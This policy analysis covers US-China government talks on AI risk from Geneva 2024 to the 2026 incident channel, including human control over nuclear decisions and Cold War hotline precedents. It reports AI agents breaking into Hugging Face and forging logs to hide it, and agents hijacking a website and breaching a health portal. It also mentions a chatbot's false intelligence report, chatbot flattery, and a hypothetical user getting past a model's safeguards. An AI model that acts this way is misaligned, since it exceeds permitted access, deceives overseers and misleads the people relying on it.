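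The delegation lists do not fit this account well. Four of the Chinese bodies deal with technology, industry or the economy, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services directly. On the US side, Chhabra and Center specialised in technology, but they held policy posts in national security and diplomacy rather than jobs testing models.

The delegation lists don't show how technical the talks were, because they give ministries and leave out most of the names. A science ministry can send an engineer or someone from its international office who has never tested a model. Technical officials may also have attended but hardly spoken.

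The choice of Yang Tao to lead is better evidence of what Beijing wanted. Geopolitechs points out that his department doesn't normally handle technical negotiations on AI governance. The newsletter thinks China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its relations with the United States, much as it had used talks on climate change. A year later, China held a similar dialogue with Britain. The head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department led that one, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the same four technical and economic bodies attended. So China had officials who work on dangerous technologies for a living, and it put its America specialists in charge when the Americans came. (Practice may also have changed in the year between the two meetings.)

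Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see "a trap" in any American proposal to limit a capability. He thought Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely wanted a channel but felt much less urgency than Washington did.

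Sullivan is a former official describing his opponents' motives two years later, and his account leaves out how the American position may have looked to Beijing. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips and refused to negotiate over the restrictions, yet it asked China to discuss the dangers of the systems those chips make possible. A Chinese official could reasonably have wondered whether safety was another argument for the same restrictions. Singer recalls that Washington rejected a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024, and he wants it to do so again. There are strong reasons for that position, but it left the Americans with little to offer a government that did not share their fears.

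It is unclear how real China's indifference was. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in very advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. If he is right, some of the dismissiveness in Geneva was a bargaining position. China was behind, so it would have had reason to play down the danger and ask about chips.

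Some observers don't think the meeting failed. Geopolitechs calls it a "setting up the table" meeting, and *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) notes that it ended without decisions or a joint statement, as expected. The American briefing supports this view, since officials had promised only a conversation. But the Los Angeles Times reports that the delegation arrived with high hopes. Both accounts can be true, because officials often lower public expectations for meetings they privately hope will go well.

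Still, the officials had said they wanted to open a channel, and Radio Free Asia's source had expected the results to influence later rounds. By that standard, the meeting can count as a success only if more talks followed.

The two governments' different aims explain the result better than the makeup of their delegations does. They could fix a lack of experts by sending some to later talks. But if Geneva stalled because one side wanted to discuss extreme risks and the other wanted relief from export controls, experts would not have resolved the disagreement. The governments would first have to agree on a subject that each wants to discuss even if it gets nothing else in return.

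### The second round that never came

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, common project or date for another meeting, and Xiao notes that the two countries held no formal dialogue on AI in the following two years. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, is therefore generous in writing that Geneva made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments.

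Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the official talks modest and treats the Lima statement as the main advance. It is hard to say how much the Geneva talks contributed to that statement. The officials had at least heard each other's views on nuclear risk, but the United States was already pressing for a promise like the one in the Lima statement before they met.

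A second round looked likely at first. Soon after the meeting, Geopolitechs predicted one because both governments had spoken warmly of continuing. Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold the second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time".

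The American account does not mention a second round. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) only lists AI safety and risk among the San Francisco commitments on which the two men discussed "next steps". A Straits Times report that appeared as Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* also attributed the announcement to Beijing alone. The Chinese account may well be accurate, because governments often leave small agreements out of their summaries. But *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University, goes further than either readout by describing a second round as "originally scheduled", although neither government had published a date.

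Donald Trump's return to office explains much of what happened next. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged Trump's team during the handover to continue them, but that the team showed little interest and preferred a hands-off approach to AI. Sullivan was part of the outgoing government and has reason to blame the next one, but Geopolitechs also describes the new administration as lukewarm about a safety dialogue and more concerned with chips and computing power.

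But Biden remained president for almost five months after the August meeting, and still no second round took place. Neither government's readout explains the delay. Chinese officials may have preferred to wait to see who won the American election in November, and the Americans may have put their remaining effort into the Lima summit.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and, according to the Fudan scholars, named AI as a promising area for cooperation. They did not restart the Geneva talks. Only Beijing had announced a second round, and it had given no date, so the Trump administration could let the talks lapse without openly breaking a promise.

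## Human control over nuclear weapons, from Lima 2024 to Shenzhen 2026

Biden and Xi agreed on one point about AI and weapons when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made this statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Two years later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the US Treasury Secretary announced that they had reached a much broader understanding about AI in military decisions. Both governments published the narrow Lima statement, but nobody outside them knows the exact terms of the Shenzhen understanding.

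### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. The Chinese version, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), is identical except that it uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". After Geneva, by contrast, each government had published its own list of topics and complaints.

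The surrounding text differed at first. The White House added that the leaders saw a need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. The readout that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted at 08:28 on 17 November omitted this sentence and any mention of AI's risks. Less than four hours later, the ministry posted a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both. Beijing therefore accepted the sentence on military AI too, though anyone who read only the first Chinese text would think it had refused.

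The nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI. Its meaning is still fairly clear, because both governments placed it beside their remarks on AI, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that it concerned AI and nuclear doctrine. Sullivan has since described the agreement in stronger terms than the published text, which only affirms the need for human control. In an interview that PBS carried, he said that the decision to use nuclear weapons "would never be handed over to an AI".

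The idea came from Washington. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports that Sullivan had earlier suggested that the nuclear powers require "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons. This means that a person must approve what a machine proposes before anything happens. Experts expected China to be receptive, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). One of them, former State Department and NSC official Joe Wang, thought anything the two countries could agree on at the time would be "low-hanging fruit".

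The agreement still took nearly a year to negotiate, Sullivan told PBS. At his briefing in Lima, a reporter noted that China had recently refused to sign an agreement reached in Seoul against using AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, replied only that the two sides had not had this agreement at the Filoli summit and had it now. Beijing may have preferred to make the promise directly to the American president.

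The Lima statement covers less than Sullivan's original idea. Command and control includes detecting an attack and preparing the information that leaders see, while the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. It is unclear which side wanted the narrower wording.

### A false alarm, from sensor to decision

The narrower wording leaves out a lot. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, China test-fires a missile towards empty desert without telling Washington. An American satellite detects the heat of the launch, and the US military uses AI at every stage of its response except the last decision.

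| Stage | What AI does | How the mistake grows | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks out launches from satellite and radar data | It classifies the test as an attack. | No |
| Analysis | Combines the alert with intercepted messages and troop movements | It interprets routine radio traffic as preparation for war. | No |
| Reporting | Writes a summary for senior officers | The summary leaves out the doubts about the data. | No |
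| Advice | Ranks the possible responses | It ranks waiting as the worst option. | No |
| Decision | Nothing | The president has a few minutes, and all the information points the same way. | Yes |
| Execution | Passes on orders and assigns targets | Forces carry out an order based on an error. | Only in part: a machine could not launch without a human decision, but could help carry one out. |

In this example, the president could start a nuclear war over a missile test while keeping exactly to the Lima statement.

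Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, worked at the detection stage. His job was to tell his superiors what the satellites had found, and the Soviet leadership would have decided whether to launch. A country could replace everyone in a job like his with software and still truthfully say that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

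AI can also make a warning look better confirmed than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand, and that the chance of a real attack on any night of the crisis is also one in a thousand. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 50%. If a second system with the same error rates but separate data also gives an alarm, the chance rises to about 99.9%. But if the second system only processes the output of the first, its agreement adds no information, and the chance is still about 50%. The president sees two systems agree in both cases, and might not know when one depends on the other.

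Even at the decision stage, the wording of the Lima statement is open to argument, because it doesn't specify when a human must decide or what the human must know at the time. A leader who feared dying in a surprise attack could order in advance that missiles launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory, and still claim to have made the decision personally. Most people would probably say that this breaks the spirit of the statement.

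### Do the earlier stages matter?

Neither government has published much about AI in its nuclear forces. During a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon called for removing the company's technology from military operations within six months. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal memo "hinted" that the military was using Anthropic's technology in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence. This is weak evidence, because work on nuclear weapons could mean scheduling maintenance as easily as warning of attacks.

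China's government has acknowledged the danger in general terms. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted by the military affairs website War on the Rocks (2026), it warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. China's armed forces also have a reason to use AI before the decision stage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

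The advice stage is the easiest for researchers to imitate. In a crisis simulation, they describe an invented confrontation to a language model, ask it to play a leader or an adviser, and record its choices. War on the Rocks reports that in such research some models, including China's DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options.

This finding is a good reason not to let such a model rank a president's options without much more testing, but it isn't a forecast. What a model recommends depends on how the researchers describe the crisis and which actions they offer, and a new version of the same model may recommend something else. Like the early biology tests, the simulations also test the model alone, so they don't show what an experienced general would do after reading its recommendation of a nuclear strike.

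Research on people who use AI suggests that a human decision-maker might not catch an error. Defense One (2026) reports a Wharton finding that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results. They rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found that chatbots' flattery gives people false confidence. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using their "gut feeling" to spot rare exceptions, as Petrov did in part.

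Neither group tested officers on duty in a missile-warning centre. Those officers have training and strict procedures, but they would also have less time than a Wharton volunteer and much more reason to fear the consequences of doing nothing.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The information was false, and AI had helped to produce it. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Many outlets repeated it over the next few days, but they relied on CNN's sources, so they don't independently confirm it.

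An analyst at a US special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, military officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence and began planning to intercept the ship. They discovered the error only shortly before the operation, when they looked more closely at the source of the information.

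CNN's evidence is stronger for some parts of this story than for others. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) gives the number of sources for each:

- Four people familiar with the episode described the plan to intercept the ship.
- Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it.
- One of those two, and another source, said that military aircraft were already in the air.
- One person said that the false information "almost started a war".

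All of the sources were anonymous. CNN couldn't find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN. An official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports, and neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Daily Beast also reports "consternation" inside the Pentagon about how the military is adopting AI and whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has given enough guidance, so some of the sources may have wanted to press for clearer rules.

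On this evidence, a chatbot's mistake probably brought the military close to boarding a Chinese ship. It is much harder to know whether war was close. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious confrontation, but Beijing could have responded in many ways short of fighting, such as protesting or detaining an American vessel. War on the Rocks repeats the claim that the episode nearly "started a war" without mentioning that its source was one unnamed person.

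In this episode, as in the invented missile example, the mistake grew during analysis and reporting, although no nuclear forces were involved and the Lima statement does not apply. The standard format probably made the problem worse, because officers trust intelligence that looks as if it has passed the usual checks. They had no obvious sign that a chatbot had drawn the central conclusion.

The error may not have been isolated. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* relates that, according to CNN's sources, AI had invented information elsewhere in the intelligence services, and younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Different parts of the government use different systems, and there is no single standard for checking their output. Officials also feel pressure to work faster. In January 2026 Hegseth had announced a strategy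 to speed up the use of AI across the military, including in intelligence.

People caught the mistake, but they had time to do so because a ship takes days or weeks to cross an ocean. A long-range missile takes about half an hour, and a president would have only part of that time to decide. The episode is therefore less reassuring about nuclear warning than its outcome suggests.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

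Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in an interview with CNBC, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He referred to AI as "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for it.

Bessent gave at least two versions of the agreement in the same interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would include decisions as small as which trucks an AI system sends to which base. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would leave smaller operations to machines, and he didn't define "major". A drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle by itself would break the first version but might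 comply with the second.

Both versions call only for humans to be "involved", whereas the Lima statement requires human control. A clerk who presses a button on a computer's instruction is involved but does not control the decision. The remarks quoted in The Straits Times do not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would count as a major military operation.

The Chinese account was different. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was a proposal about AI in general, and it doesn't mention military decisions or describe an agreement. The Chinese readout of Xi's visit to the White House in September had already contained almost the same phrase.

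VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so the main evidence for it is Bessent's interview. He is reasonably well placed to know, because he has led much of the contact with Beijing on AI, and nothing in Xinhua's account contradicts him. But he was presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, and as Treasury Secretary he doesn't command any of the forces it would apply to. The safest reading is that the two presidents expressed a shared view in conversation, and that their militaries have no common text to base orders on.

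Even if both militaries had followed Bessent's wording exactly, it would not have prevented the planned operation against the Chinese ship, because humans were involved throughout. An analyst questioned the chatbot and sent out the result, officers planned the interception, and armed personnel would have carried it out. Nearly all of them were relying on the same wrong answer.

Liao pointed to the same gap in his comments to VOA. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants governments to do this "homework" before an error kills many people.

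### Are these statements worth anything?

Sullivan said in his Lima briefing that he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Sceptics can argue that, if he was right, neither country gave up anything it had or was about to get. Neither country could check whether the other had kept its word, and a state that secretly automated part of its launch system would have every reason to keep repeating the Lima statement.

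The agreement took a year to negotiate, which is some evidence that it was less trivial than it looks. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) calls it the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI, and concedes that it may sound like an easy win. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) judged it a big victory for Biden. But a long negotiation doesn't prove that China gave up much. China was resisting talks on nuclear arms at the time, and it may have delayed to avoid appearing to start them.

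A better argument for the statement is that it could make automating retaliation harder in the future. A country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders will be more tempted to automate retaliation as missiles become faster and AI improves. An officer or official who opposes such a system can point out that the president has publicly rejected it. This would not stop a determined leader, but the government would have to either break its word or keep the system secret, which would make the system much less useful for deterring an attack. This effect is hard to measure because it would consist of systems not being built.

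Supporters also hope that simple statements will lead to talks on harder issues. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that one has to "start somewhere" and build from basic principles. Messmer (2026), director of the international security programme at Chatham House, a London think tank, wrote before the presidents' May summit that the statement had reduced fears of automated launches and, perhaps more importantly, shown that the major powers could agree on the subject.

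So far the record gives this hope only modest support. The Lima statement did not revive the official talks on AI, and Sullivan admitted at the time that he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward. When the two sides did start talking again in 2026, China was already willing to use the phrase "human control", and according to War on the Rocks, the Chinese readout of September echoes Lima. Unlike the Geneva talks, the phrase has survived a change of American president. It has also become vaguer, since in Lima it applied to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and by Shenzhen Xi was applying it to AI as a whole.

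A broader declaration would therefore not necessarily be an improvement. The two governments could do more by working on the stages before the decision. Messmer suggests that each side share its assessment of how particular systems could lead to nuclear escalation, so that the other can correct any mistakes in it. She also wants them to add AI emergencies to their plans and exercises for crisis communication. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could be one place to do this. Neither proposal would require China to discuss the size of its arsenal, which it refuses to do.

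Each government can fix some of the weaknesses by itself. It can require analysts to mark every conclusion that came from an AI system, and officers to check whether two warnings come from separate data. Neither measure depends on trusting a rival, and a military that has nearly boarded the wrong ship has reason enough to adopt both. Telling the other side about them would also be fairly low-risk, since a rule for labelling intelligence reports doesn't reveal their contents.

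According to Deccan Herald, Sullivan had also suggested that China give advance notice of its ballistic missile tests to the United States and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. At the time, Russia had such arrangements with both the United States and China, but the United States and China had none with each other. Although this proposal doesn't involve AI, it would do the most to prevent the false alarm in the invented example, because advance notice would give a warning officer a reason to doubt the computer at the detection stage, before the error spread. It is also much easier to check than a promise about human control, because the United States could compare the tests that satellites detect with China's announcements.

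## The 2026 AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but their announcement did not define an incident or name an office to issue the warnings. Advance notice of a missile test, by comparison, is easy to arrange because both sides know what a missile test is and which office announces it. The channel came out of a new government dialogue on AI, which Trump and Xi approved in Beijing in May and discussed again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

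### From Beijing to Shenzhen

A week before the Beijing summit, Mitchell (2026), in *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that both governments were considering official talks. On 19 May, a few days after Trump's visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold them. His remarks, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date, agenda or participants. Guo spoke of both promoting AI's development and improving its governance, much the same broad framing Beijing had used for Geneva. Bessent stated a narrower purpose that month, which was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

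By 21 July, reporters had learned that the talks would probably take place in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

That same month, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer on its own.) *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that the agents forged logs to hide what they had done, and that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for agents. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

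The presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months before the Hugging Face break-in, but the break-in probably changed what officials wanted to discuss. Chen's sources said in early September that Washington hoped to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The Americans also planned to complain about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which they accuse Chinese companies of doing to American models. Nothing on the proposed agenda that Chen describes concerned biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

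Bessent was to lead for the United States. China was considering Vice Premier He Lifeng, his usual counterpart, or Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top committee who coordinates technology policy. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might also attend. All of them are much more senior than the officials who went to Geneva. In 2024 the Americans had been the ones pushing for talks on AI risk, but now, according to Chen, Chinese officials kept stressing the talks' importance and saw them as a major result for the coming summit. A Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October".

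It is unclear whether the mid-September session took place as a separate meeting. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) mentions a round of trade talks held in New York just before the visit. Bessent and He lead the two trade teams. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in his preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. According to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, he described a formal mechanism for warnings about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The governments later announced when the "next" exchange on AI would be, which suggests that they counted one as already held. The officials most likely held the AI talks alongside the trade talks.

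The presidents met at the White House on 24 and 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), three analysts at an American security institute, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on the 25th that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. The White House fact sheet, posted late that evening, included the dialogue and the incident channel.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and that nobody should have illusions about their differences. The channel was apparently not yet working, because *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet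 Sputnik, reports that the two governments were still setting it up.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. This may have been the exchange due by that month, depending on what the governments count as an exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had guessed in September that "next exchange" meant the presidents' meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, and Bessent later described the understanding on military decisions. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

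So on a generous reading, the exchange took place on time, but it cannot have gone very deep. The meeting lasted an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the presidents also had trade, Taiwan, Iran and drugs to discuss. It is unclear whether AI specialists from the two governments met separately that month. More is public about the Board of Trade, which the leaders also approved in May. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the board had met for the first time on 13 November, by video, and that a working group on farm trade would meet soon.

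The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The September texts schedule no AI exchange after November. According to the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, the two sides promised to cooperate more on AI and to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Officials could therefore use the Miami summit to set dates and rules for the AI dialogue, but nothing in those texts requires them to.

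### The two September texts

The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and a local news site in Oklahoma reprinted its main points as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's version a day later as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

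| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it. | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it. |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
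| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". | No mention |
| Iran | It can never have a nuclear weapon. | It should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump argued for negotiations that include Russia. | No mention |
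| Military crises | No mention | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No mention | No mention |

The two sides' lines on AI match far more closely than their accounts of the Geneva talks did. Officials must have agreed on the wording, and neither side attached a complaint to it. The American version has "by November" and the Chinese version has "in November". The difference hardly matters, though the American wording would have allowed the October meeting that the Treasury had mentioned.

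The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to a new term, "super intelligence" (SI), but Beijing's later account of the same meeting didn't use it. The Korea Times reports that Trump prefers the term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Superintelligence ordinarily means a system that far exceeds human ability, so a strict reader could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" doesn't cover a chatbot that helps someone grow a pathogen. Washington almost certainly doesn't mean this, since Bessent uses SI for AI in general. But the American text applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them, and a government could use that ambiguity to avoid sending an embarrassing warning.

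The officials took less care over the word "incident" than over other wording. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September both texts used "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". InfoCom notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, no list of events that would justify using it and no description of what each side would share. Arab48 adds that the document doesn't identify the agencies that would run it.

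### Where the weapons went

In the official texts on the dialogue, neither government names biological, chemical or nuclear weapons as an AI risk. Guo didn't mention them in May. The September texts refer to nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran and with arms control. In the parts of his November speech that reporters quoted, Bessent discussed testing, human judgement and warnings but didn't say what the tests would look for.

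The governments also don't promise in either September document to keep models from non-state actors, which was Bessent's aim in May. Xi came closest at the White House, when he proposed that the two countries "work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", as Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026) reports. Misuse could mean fraud or faked videos as easily as a biological attack. When Bessent mentioned non-state groups again before the summit, he was talking about cyberattacks.

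This shift is understandable because officials had just seen AI agents break into real companies, whereas nobody has publicly traced an outbreak to a chatbot. The vague wording may help, because either side can raise biological weapons under "risks" without reopening the text, and officials may already have done so in private. The planned exchange on testing would be a natural place to raise them, since American developers already test for dangerous biology before they release a model. But a warning line needs clearer wording, because the person on duty has to know whether a particular case belongs on it.

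### What the Cold War lines settled in advance

Governments setting up a warning line have to decide what triggers a message, who sends it, what it contains and who can act on it. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the new channel "nuclear-hotline-style" in its headline, but the hotline was one of several lines that Washington and Moscow set up, and those lines differed on these points.

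The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive and be decoded. The hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular belief. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, so that leaders had an exact text and some time to think about it. The agreement did not list which events called for using the line, so leaders judged for themselves when something was urgent enough.

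The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft to help it. The Soviets could have seen those aircraft heading towards the fighting and concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. The message gave the Soviets the right explanation before they settled on a wrong one, without limiting what either military could do.

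The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 worked at a much lower level, between the American and Soviet navies. Their warships had been shadowing each other closely and sometimes colliding. Under the agreement, captains had to stay clear of the other side's formations and could not aim guns or missile launchers at its ships in mock attacks. Each side had to announce dangerous exercises on the high seas, normally three to five days ahead. After a collision, the navies exchanged information through the naval attachés in their embassies, and officers from both sides met every year to review what had gone wrong. The officers understood ships and could settle most complaints without involving politicians. They continued to meet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped.

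In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1988. Staff were on duty day and night, mostly to send routine notices, such as the date and area of a planned missile launch. The notices followed agreed formats, so officers could send them without negotiating the wording or involving a president. Either side could also send voluntary goodwill messages. Leaders still had the hotline for a crisis. The routine work gave staff at both centers practice with hundreds of ordinary messages before an unusual one arrived.

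The AI channel will probably need something from each of these. The experts whom VOA interviewed don't agree on the trigger:

- Paul Triolo thinks that a likely one is an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do heavy economic damage. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident.
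- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident touched nuclear command and control, she wants the message to reach both leaders quickly.

Sisson's last point suggests a channel with two levels, in which specialists exchange ordinary notices and can quickly alert senior leaders in the rare case that could start a war. Presidents would hardly ever use a channel reserved for them, but a warning sent only to specialists might not reach generals before they decided how to respond.

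In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The two sides would use it to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for warnings and review each incident. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The plan resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement in its reviews and the 1987 centres in its procedures. They also propose including industry representatives, who were not needed for the Cold War communication lines.

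Governments owned the missiles and warships, so they knew what their own forces were doing, but a private company is usually the first to learn of an AI incident. Triolo therefore says that each government would have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it before the two governments could agree on when to notify each other. According to VOA, he also thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

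### A biological case, step by step

Suppose a safety reviewer at an American AI company finds that a user bypassed the model's safeguards over several weeks and received substantial help towards producing a dangerous pathogen. Payment records point to a city in China, though the user connected through a third country. Nobody is ill, and the company doesn't know the user's real name.

1. The company has to decide whether to tell the US government. It could simply close the account, which stops the help but also warns the user. Anthropic banned accounts and published an account of five biological cases in 2026, and that was its own choice. *No published rule:* whether a company must report such a case for the channel, to which office and how quickly.

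2. An official has to decide whether this is an "incident". Under Triolo's trigger it isn't, because no agent broke into anything. Chan's example requires harm, and there is none yet. It might count as a deliberate attack in Sisson's scheme, but only if she would include the preparation of one. Bessent's description from before the summit covers cyberattacks, which leaves this case out too. *No published rule:* whether biological misuse counts, and whether the governments should wait for harm.

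3. Someone has to approve the warning. The user might be a terrorist, a student with a foolish sense of curiosity or a scientist doing legitimate work on a vaccine. A government that waits for certainty will probably be too late, and one that passes on every suspicion will teach the other side to ignore it. *No published rule:* how sure the sender must be, and who signs.

4. An official writes the message. The conversation with the model would be the most useful evidence, but it is also dangerous, since it contains the help that the user should never have received. An explanation of how the user got past the safeguards would show others how to do it. The payment records could lead police to a person who may be innocent, in a country where the accused has few protections against the state. *No published rule:* what the message must contain, what it must leave out and how the other side may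 use it.

5. Beijing receives it. The duty officer needs to recognise the message, get it translated and know whom to call. An alert is worthless if nobody picks it up, as happened with a defence hotline in 2023. *No published rule:* who receives the warning, and how soon they must acknowledge it.

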